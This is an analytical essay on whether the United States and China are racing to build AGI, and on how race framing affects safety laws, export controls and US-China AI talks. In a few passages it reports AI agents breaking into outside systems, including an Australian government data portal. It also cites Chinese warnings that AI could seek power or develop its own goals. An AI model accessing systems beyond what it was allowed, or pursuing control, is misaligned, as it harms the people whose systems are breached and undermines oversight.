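In a trust dilemma, a state should race only if it expects its rival to race, so the American case for racing depends partly on what China is doing. "China is racing" can mean that the Chinese government is trying to build AGI before the United States does, that Chinese companies are trying to, or only that the two countries compete in technology. The last is plainly true. Several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, although they have much less money and compute for it than their American rivals. American calls for a new Manhattan Project are based on the first claim, but there is little public evidence that the Chinese government is racing to AGI.

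### How the American finish line moved

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the reaction, including a sponsored article in The Atlantic in which the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS presented AI as a technological contest at least as important as the space race. The fear was of losing technological leadership in general and had little to do with AGI.

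In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was underprepared. It recommended increasing the Pentagon's AI spending fivefold and tightening export controls on chipmaking equipment. WIRED traced the October 2022 chip controls to a small group of officials, including Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission and had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford.

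AGI became the goal of the race after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Transformer, people around President Biden came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give whoever reached it first permanent dominance. If so, slowing China down was as useful as speeding America up. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission stated the goal most plainly in 2024, when it called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall et al.). In his farewell address in January 2025, Biden insisted that America, not China, must lead the world in developing AI.

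The Trump administration still describes a race, but it has changed what counts as winning. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, one of the administration's AI advisers, dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as harmful and "effectively proven wrong". If AGI isn't close, there is less reason to keep chips from China and more reason to sell American technology everywhere, which fits David Sacks's view that market share determines who wins. By October 2025, Phenomenal World (2025) was describing the export of American chips, data storage and models as the administration's new priority. The *AI Action Plan* still compared the contest to the space race, though Arbel and Tokson point out that AI has no equivalent of planting a flag on the Moon.

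American officials have since described the race as having several different goals. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has called military AI a race in which "speed wins". In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China is "trailing substantially" and that the United States wants to keep its lead, a goal with no end point. Hindustan Times' *Xi-Trump meeting* cites a Reuters report from August 2026 that Washington was preparing to warn dozens of countries that joining a Chinese AI framework could exclude them from an American-led coalition. That is a contest for customers and allies. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to call AI "super intelligence". Because they were renaming all AI, their use of the phrase doesn't show that either man was aiming for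 superintelligence in the usual sense.

These goals lead to opposite policies. Selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China makes sense if the United States wants market share, but very little sense if it wants to reach AGI first. Rendall and colleagues conclude from the repeated loosening of export controls that the American government hasn't consistently been racing either.

### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

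Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, makes the best-known case against the race story in a 2026 book chapter, "The Most Dangerous Fiction". He argues that the race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. In the passages reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he says the existing race to AGI is mainly between American companies. His opinion article *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* contrasts those companies' pursuit of superintelligence with China's long-term development goals.

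His claim is narrower than the title suggests. He calls it fiction that China is already trying to win a race for a permanent lead in AI. He doesn't deny that the two countries compete, and he considers it plausible that AI will at some point become capable enough for the leader to hold its lead indefinitely.

He worries that the story could become self-fulfilling. Chinese officials who keep hearing that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the others may decide that they can't let the United States get there alone. If they then start a crash programme, Americans will take it as proof that they were right. Arbel and Tokson call this a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true through the actions it inspires. An anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) likewise argues that the framing's power comes less from its accuracy than from its ability to fulfil itself.

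China has often responded to outside pressure by building its own technology. The Hindustan Times, citing Fortune, gives several examples. China developed its own nuclear weapons and missiles after the Soviet Union withdrew its experts, and built a space station after an American law kept it out of the international one. The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996 contributed to its decision to build BeiDou, its alternative to GPS. In these cases, China was reacting to exclusion or a military threat, not to how foreigners described a contest. The examples suggest that chip controls would push China towards self-reliance whatever Americans called the competition. Calling it a race could still add to the effect by making such controls easier to pass or by convincing Beijing that their purpose is domination.

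Ó hÉigeartaigh also explains how a country could join a race to superintelligence even if most of its leaders don't believe in it. Some officials will want to win because they expect superintelligence. Others will think it is fantasy but support many of the same measures because they want their country to lead in an important technology. He considers such differences dangerous in themselves, and asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if decision-makers had disagreed vastly about how destructive the bomb was.

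### Who promotes the story

In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim published a study, *When the Chips Are Down*, of how technology companies have used the race story. Lu's article in Transformer draws on it and gives many examples:

- In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up.
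- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Two years earlier he had gone jogging around Tiananmen Square in an effort to charm the Chinese government.
- The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI cited China in urging the Pentagon to spend more on AI. Both won contracts, worth up to $10 billion for Palantir and $249 million for Scale AI.
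- OpenAI's submission for the *AI Action Plan* mentions China more than 30 times and cites the rivalry in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

*AI Arms Race 2.0*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, calls the merging of economic and security goals "a critical asset" for American AI companies because it brings them government support.

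The examples show that companies gained from the race story and told it when they wanted something. Nvidia and Anthropic also draw opposite conclusions from the same race, which is suspicious because each recommends what would help its own business. Nvidia, which sells chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter controls on chips.

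But none of this shows whether they believe what they say. Someone who sincerely feared China would use the same arguments, and might have gone into the defence business for that reason. Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after his essays appeared, and it now manages more than $1.5 billion, much of it in energy, chips and data centres. The fund gives him an interest in the race, but we would also expect a believer to invest this way. The best evidence of bad faith is Altman's claim about a Chinese project, since he could have backed it up if it were true. An official's conclusion that "it was just being used as a sales pitch" is damaging, but it is still one person's opinion.

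Companies also did not have to persuade an unwilling government. Senior Biden officials seem to have been sincere about wanting to beat China, though they may have picked up the idea from people in the industry. Axios reporters who interviewed them found them blunter about it in private than in public, which would be odd if they used the race only to win over voters.

Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds the centre where Lu is a resident journalist. The foundation funded RAND and a Georgetown University research centre, both of which the article lists among the organisations that shaped Biden's approach to the race. It also gave OpenAI $30 million. The article criticises a network that its funder helped to build, so the funding probably didn't dictate its conclusions. But Hashim, who edits Transformer, co-wrote the study,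 so the article isn't independent support for it.

### What Beijing's plans aim for

China's main AI policy, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, Transformer reports. We might expect it to if Beijing were organising a race to AGI. The policy is similar to the Internet+ policy of 2015, and aims to get AI into as many industries as possible, chiefly to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. In an article for the state newspaper People's Daily, China's economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. All three made countries richer and stronger, but no country came to dominate the world by getting electricity a few months before a rival.

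Xi's own interest also seems practical. According to Enikos' *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, a Greek summary of New York Times reporting, he visited a technology park near Beijing in February and watched two robotic hands thread a needle. The government hopes robots will replace retiring workers and digital versions of city specialists will treat patients in poor rural areas. Political control matters too. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) describes officials as intent on spreading AI use at home in ways they can monitor and steer.

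China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which Transformer takes to mean that the government has not committed to any approach. According to *AI push moves innovation into everyday life* (2026), from the Chinese state news service ECNS, the Communist Party's recommendations for the plan list embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines) alongside nuclear fusion, quantum technology and 6G mobile networks. They also call for exploring "diverse technology road maps". This wording suggests that the government wants a stake in AGI, but it would probably write more urgently if it thought national survival depended on it.

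The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", so the plan may refer to models with many uses rather than to AI that matches human abilities. Chinese officials who use the term don't necessarily mean the goal that Americans have in mind.

Published plans are fairly good evidence of Beijing's priorities, because local officials and companies need to know what the government wants. They are weaker evidence about a military project, which no government would announce. The plans are also ambitious, as the 2030 goal shows. TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* reports that at his first formal meeting with ministers in 2026, Xi called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and urged a "whole-of-nation" effort to develop Chinese technology.

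### Compute and money

A government that wanted AGI quickly, and expected to get it through large training runs, would give its best chips to one or two laboratories. Transformer finds no concerted attempt by the Chinese government to centralise compute. TechRadar reports that earlier building instead left national data centres with idle capacity, which the authorities have begun to sell off. Xi has warned provincial governments against reckless spending. The city of Beijing does offer free computing power to companies in the park that Xi visited, but it is worth only tens of millions of dollars, and the park has hundreds of companies.

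That could change. During the same visit, Xi said China should make full use of its ability to concentrate resources on major projects. If the state used its power to take over scattered chips, the case that Beijing is racing to AGI would be much stronger.

China's spending on AI is large, but it doesn't show that China is trying to build AGI, because much of the money could go to factory robots or chip plants. Enikos cites an estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, or about $8 billion a year. American private investment in AI reached $285 billion in 2025. The Chinese government and state banks promised hundreds of billions of dollars in additional funding that year. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* mentions a pledge of one trillion yuan, roughly $145 billion, for AI and robotics, which may be part of the same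 total.

Either country can look far ahead in AI spending, depending on which money we count. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The $8 billion a year from Chinese state-guided funds is more than four times the $1.8 billion that the Pentagon requested for AI in 2024. But if we include American private investment, China was almost certainly spending less than the United States.

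### What Chinese companies want

The case for a race is stronger if we look at companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive calls it his company's primary objective. Some also talk about AI that improves itself, which American advocates of racing expect to turn a small lead into a decisive one. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but are not yet thinking much about superintelligence.

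Some of this talk may be aimed at investors and recruits, as similar talk in California may be. Transformer points out that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Even so, several Chinese developers have stayed within about seven months of the American frontier, which would have been very hard without a deliberate effort to keep up.

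Their strategy may also reflect limited resources. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on compute wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If limited resources explain their restraint, they might behave more like American companies once they had enough chips. So evidence that they aren't racing to AGI today is only weak evidence that they don't want to.

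A Chinese laboratory that is interested in robots may still be pursuing AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, believe that AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. If they are right, a policy of putting AI into machines could lead to AGI as well as to better factories. Americans who look only for large language models might then miss the most important part of Chinese research.

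CSET, the Georgetown centre that shaped Biden's approach, also thinks some American commentators have gone too far. It agrees that China is ahead in spreading AI through society and that the United States focuses too narrowly on language models as a route to AGI. But it warns against concluding from this that China has played down its other ambitions in AI.

### Changes since mid-2026

Beijing's language has become more competitive. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* reported that in September 2026 a top official called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. Xi has said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally. These statements make it harder to argue that only Westerners describe AI as a contest. They are good evidence that the two states compete in technology, which a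 Five-Year Plan built around self-reliance already supported, but the official was not necessarily talking about AGI.

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) goes further, describing two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. He and Ó hÉigeartaigh agree about the companies. Their disagreement about the superpowers is partly over what counts as a race, because both governments are clearly trying to get ahead in AI, but neither is clearly organising its country around reaching AGI.

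Chinese officials have also begun to discuss dangers that only very advanced AI would pose. In 2025 the country's internet regulator warned of sudden leaps in intelligence that could lead AI to seek power and compete with humanity for control. In July 2026 Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. He also objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security too far, a criticism of American chip controls. In November the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that after an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop its own goals and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by jacquesthibs, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

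The Qiushi article may represent only the journal's own view, and it doesn't call for slowing down. Its term for an intelligence explosion can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. Still, the article weakens the argument that China isn't racing because its leaders think superintelligence is science fiction. It doesn't show that they are racing, since taking superintelligence seriously has led some Americans to demand a Manhattan Project and others to demand a halt. We don't know which Xi would favor.

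Many of the people who build the models seem less worried. Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told Mint that the technology is still too immature to pose an existential threat soon. They also think they trail the Americans by months or more. They have no plans to slow down, but they may be trying to catch up by building a better product rather than to reach AGI first.

### What secrecy could hide

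All of this comes from public sources. Rendall and colleagues say only that China is not obviously racing "at any rate in public", and add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. But according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Chinese authorities have reportedly warned leading AI figures against travelling to the United States, where they might be detained or pressed for confidential information, although a government could give that advice to protect any valuable industry.

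A secret project would also need compute, which China is short of. If Beijing quietly took a fifth of all Chinese AI compute, or about 2 percent of the world's, an American company with a quarter of American compute would still have nearly nine times as much. The secret project would be almost ten months behind that company if compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, as in the earlier illustration. To do better, it would need a superior method or so many chips that Chinese companies would notice the loss. Outsiders could easily miss a project of this size, but it would be unlikely to win a race.

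The Chinese government also lets companies publish their best models, which suggests that it doesn't expect those models to give it power over its rivals. If it did, it would have a strong reason to stop them. But Chinese models are currently months behind, so publishing them gives American laboratories little they lack, and it wins users abroad. The policy might change if a Chinese company took the lead, though a company could also stop publishing just to protect its revenue. A clearer sign of a race would be Beijing moving chips and researchers from rival companies into a single project.

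## How race framing affects safety rules and negotiations

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that race rhetoric could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. Governments had few AI rules or AI talks at the time. They now have enough of both to check the warning. Race framing could do harm in four ways:

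- Lawmakers treat safety rules as a handicap.
- Each state reads the other's defensive steps as hostile.
- Politicians and scientists pay a political price for contact with the rival.
- People who argue for restraint lose influence in their own country.

The rivalry is real, so all of these could happen even if nobody used the word "race". This makes it hard to work out what the framing adds.

### Safety rules as a handicap

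Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* for the belief that the national security gain from each extra month of speed outweighs any risk that oversight could remove. Abiri doesn't dispute that the countries are racing, but he asks whether deregulation would help a country win. He finds that it would help only if extra speed produced a lasting lead, safety rules slowed developers considerably, and racing ahead without safeguards made the country safer overall.

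Abiri thinks all three are false. He argues against a lasting lead by citing a fall in the gap between American and Chinese models from nine to two percent in 13 months. Those percentages come from Arena ratings, which have an arbitrary zero, so they are a poor measure of the gap's size. By the better measures, China has stayed about seven months behind since 2023. Abiri is therefore right that each American advantage disappears within months, but the United States has kept gaining new ones.

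He argues that good regulation often helps innovation, and that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". He acknowledges that much of the research he relies on is about environmental rules. The comparison with AI is loose, because carmakers usually have years to prepare for a new standard, while AI companies release models every few months.

In the earlier illustration, where the leader has seven times the follower's compute, the American lead would shrink by roughly a week if safety tests used 5 percent of American companies' compute. A rule that delayed every release by a month would shorten the public lead by one month in total, because the delays would not accumulate. A rule would keep reducing the lead only if it slowed research itself year after year. Opponents of strict liability fear that it would do this by discouraging companies from building or publishing models at all.

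As for security, Abiri expects deregulation to leave everyone more exposed to hacking and disinformation soon, to biological weapons later, and eventually to AI that people can't control. This argument is convincing only for rules that reduce those dangers. A rule that mainly produced paperwork would slow development somewhat without making anyone safer, and no American law can stop an attacker from using a Chinese model.

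Some officials accept the trade that Abiri describes. Arbel and Tokson report that when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to adopt more AI, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting AI to do what people intend.

In other cases the race looks more like a justification given afterward. Trump's party promised in 2024 to rescind President Biden's executive order on AI, and he did so on the day the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 came out. David Sacks later said that R1 proved Trump right, and that the order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". But since 2023 China has required many of its own companies to pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public, although the rules are largely about political content.

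### SB 1047 and the fight over state laws

Critics of race framing most often cite California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, test for catastrophic risks, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. Transformer reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which warned in 2024 that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

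The legislature passed SB 1047 anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his veto message doesn't mention China. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Newsom may have had reasons he left out, and opponents had also argued that the bill would hurt start-ups and open-weight models. Still, the legislators heard the argument about China and voted for the bill, so SB 1047 is weak evidence that race framing defeats safety rules.

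The same argument came up in Congress in 2025, when the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Senator Ted Cruz said that America should beat China by innovating faster, "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Supporters of the ban warned in advertisements that "we can't let China get the upper hand". The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, also ran advertisements about the race, and its head argued that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead.

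The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Opposition was weaker than that count suggests, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Cruz voted for removal. But the ban failed in a Republican-controlled Senate despite the race argument, opposed by senators, governors and attorneys general who wanted to protect children or keep their states' powers. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, again citing a race with America's adversaries. The order can't repeal state laws, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage some states from passing them.

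California and New York have passed AI safety laws despite the race framing. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and takes effect in January 2027. SB 53 leaves out the audits and shutdown requirement of SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed. Fear of China may have helped weaken SB 53, but so may ordinary lobbying and the earlier veto.

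### Defensive steps that look hostile

The US government says its chip controls keep American technology out of Chinese weapons, while the Chinese government sees them as an attempt to hold China back. In December 2024, after the Biden administration expanded the controls, China restricted exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and other minerals used in semiconductors and defence systems. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that many observers saw this as retaliation. Each government could present its own restrictions as protective, but they made the other country's industry more vulnerable.

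Something similar happened in November 2026, when the Commerce Department announced that it would require licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from using the chips through data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, as HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* recounts. This time the quarrel didn't escalate immediately, and a week later the ministry extended its suspension of the mineral ban by two months.

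American officials know that their policy can look hostile to Beijing. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said in December that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China" or regime change, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). He also said that Washington insists on a favourable balance of power in the region, which a suspicious Chinese official could take as a milder description of the same policy.

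China would object to losing chips no matter what Americans called the contest. Arbel and Tokson write that the race metaphor "manufactures" a security dilemma, but they argue this rather than measure it. Race framing is most likely to matter when a policy's purpose is unclear. China could see a chip control as a limited safeguard or as the start of a campaign to dominate it. The White House's AI strategy opens by announcing a race for global dominance, which makes the second interpretation easier to believe.

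A government that expected its rival to do anything to win would also be harder to convince that an AI accident was not an attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche asks what would happen if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in this way. In a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he writes that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it had not ordered an attack.

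### The missile gap

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s shows how a false belief about a rival's lead can shape policy. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The following year, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

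The missile gap favoured the United States. By September 1961, using satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably four. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, but the administration still expanded its missile programmes. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet Union was building quickly to catch up.

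McNamara said that year that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He described an "action-reaction" pattern, in which each side built weapons because it expected the other to. The belief in a missile gap does not fully explain the buildup, because the armed forces wanted more missiles anyway and the Kennedy administration kept building after it learned that the gap did not exist. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

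This mistake is less likely with AI, because American evaluators can test released Chinese models. But they can't test a secret project. Some people in Washington also still warn that China is about to overtake the United States, despite the published evaluations.

### The price of talking to the rival

In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel in Washington with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, said lawmakers who called for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

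A famous senator can survive this sort of criticism, but a junior researcher who hopes for a government job might decline an invitation to avoid it, and outsiders would never hear about that. It is therefore difficult to measure how much the criticism discourages contact, and the effect could be larger than it appears from the public quarrels.

Top leaders seem to risk much less than others by talking to China. In September, Bessent himself led the American side in the first AI dialogue with China. Trump met Xi in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve AI talks. A spying scandal at Nvidia broke shortly before the Shenzhen summit, but the summit went ahead. Military contacts grew as well. Officials met in Washington in early November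 to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters between the two countries' forces.

A leader with a reputation for toughness can often talk to a rival without looking weak, as Richard Nixon did when he went to Beijing in 1972. Race framing may help a leader build that reputation, but scientists and opposition politicians who talk to the rival could still look weak. This matters because governments often rely on informal contacts between scientists to work out what an agreement could contain.

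### Advocates of restraint at home

In July 2025 Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the White House published its *AI Action Plan*. A Chinese participant in one discussion pointed to the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, and said it made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails.

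This is plausible, because an official who proposes stricter testing needs an answer when colleagues ask why China should slow down while the United States is openly trying to dominate it. But it is one unnamed person's view, retold by an American, and Chinese participants at such meetings have a reason to blame American policy. Official Chinese warnings have also become stronger since then. By November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal was discussing an "intelligence explosion" that could threaten human survival. There are still Chinese advocates of guardrails, though they might have achieved more without the American plan.

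In the United States, well-funded opponents of regulation use the race argument. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million and promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

Even so, calls for restraint became louder in 2026, and some came from people who had promoted the race. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". In November 2026, as Meta's chief AI officer, he wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of AI a thousand times more capable than themselves. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, though Wang had not asked for a pause. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human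 control of military SI* describes his essay and her call.

Dario Amodei argued in 2024 for a lasting American advantage, but in September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed. That summer, companies had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Frightening incidents may encourage restraint more than race framing discourages it.

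The calls did not persuade the president to slow development. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report on a speech by Bessent. This is better evidence than the campaign against SB 1047, because the decision-maker gave the race as his reason. But Trump dislikes regulation in most industries, and he might have been reluctant even if China had no AI companies.

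### SALT I and the value of parity

The best-known Cold War limits on nuclear weapons came when the two sides were close to parity. President Lyndon Johnson proposed talks on missiles in early 1967, when the Soviet Union had less than half as many intercontinental missiles as the United States. A freeze would have locked in the Soviet disadvantage. The talks, known as SALT, began in November 1969, when the two countries had roughly equal numbers. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 also contributed to the delay.

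The two countries signed the first agreements, SALT I, in May 1972. A treaty restricted missile defences, and a second agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years, allowing the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054. American leaders could accept the lower number because they had more bombers and roughly twice as many nuclear warheads. So parity didn't require equality in every weapon, but each side had to believe it could accept the overall balance.

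SALT I also depended on what the two sides could check. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Neither could see how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement didn't limit warheads. Both countries then put several warheads on each missile, and their arsenals kept growing. An AI agreement that limited data centres, which are visible by satellite, would have a similar problem if companies kept improving their training methods, which satellites can't detect.

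The United States negotiated SALT I while American politicians were still talking about Soviet superiority. When the Senate considered the resulting freeze on missile launchers, Senator Henry Jackson won support for an amendment asking that future treaties not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. Negotiators can therefore reach an agreement while people at home are still focused on who is ahead, though that focus may make the next agreement harder to reach.

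Smaller agreements don't need parity. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, although the United States had several times as many nuclear weapons. The hotline didn't weaken either side militarily. The test ban weakened both somewhat, but they could keep testing underground.

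A state behind in AI might make the argument China now makes about nuclear weapons. The state newspaper Global Times, in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), calls nuclear negotiations between China, Russia and the United States unfair and unrealistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller. If Beijing thinks the same way about AI, it will probably refuse a limit that would keep Chinese models seven months behind indefinitely. Washington might refuse any limit that let China catch up.

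### The talks of 2024 to 2026

President Biden, who also described AI as a contest with China, reached the first notable agreement in November 2024, when he and Xi agreed that people, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The declaration included no inspections and ruled out something neither government had said it wanted to do. American and Chinese officials had held one round of AI talks in Geneva that May, which ended without a joint statement.

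Trump's government went further in 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying that the first AI dialogue took place in September as part of trade negotiations. Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold regular exchanges on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical, but the American one has "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI".

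The day after the White House announced this, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. On 28 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told other leaders that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he added that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

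Trump and Xi met the same day. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This would cover far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But VOA points out that the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement released after the talks. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should keep AI under human control and guard against its safety risks, but it doesn't mention military limits.

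Even if both leaders meant what Bessent described, nobody has explained how it would work. One open question, raised in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, is whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike, which could mean thousands more decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than their enemies. Making an officer check each target would take away much of that speed, for the Americans as well. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has said how it would monitor compliance.

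The incident channel also lacks details. Stephen Wu, an investor who commented on the plan, asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, suggests settling this at the next talks. Its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, based partly on conversations with people close to the Chinese negotiators, proposes that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report.

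The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether the meeting took place or what it produced. The leaders' summit in Shenzhen had already given AI some attention, but its only reported result on military AI is the understanding Bessent described.

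### What the record can prove

Race framing doesn't make talks impossible. On 20 November, the day after his meeting with Xi, Trump said both that the two countries could build safeguards together and that "Whoever wins SI wins". American leaders used much the same race language in July 2025, when there was no AI dialogue, and in September 2026, when there was one, so that language can't by itself explain why the talks began.

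Race framing could still limit what the talks achieve, because an agreement is easiest to reach when neither government thinks it will slow its own progress. The governments have agreed to exchange views, report accidents and, if Bessent is right, keep people involved in major military actions. They have not agreed to train smaller models, delay a release or buy fewer chips. In an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition" and also that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

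However, rivalry alone could produce the same result. Two governments that distrusted each other would start with agreements that required little of them, even if both called AI a shared scientific project. To isolate the effect of the framing, we would need similar rivals who describe their competition differently, or one rivalry in which the language changes and little else does. The period from 2024 to 2026 provides neither, because the president, the chip controls, the trade dispute and the abilities of AI models all changed while the language stayed much the same.

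Experiments can isolate the effect of wording, at least on the public. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe included one in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted in June 2018. All respondents first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more, while the others read one of three further texts: a call to stay ahead of China, a warning that an arms race could lead to war, or a warning about AI's danger to humanity.

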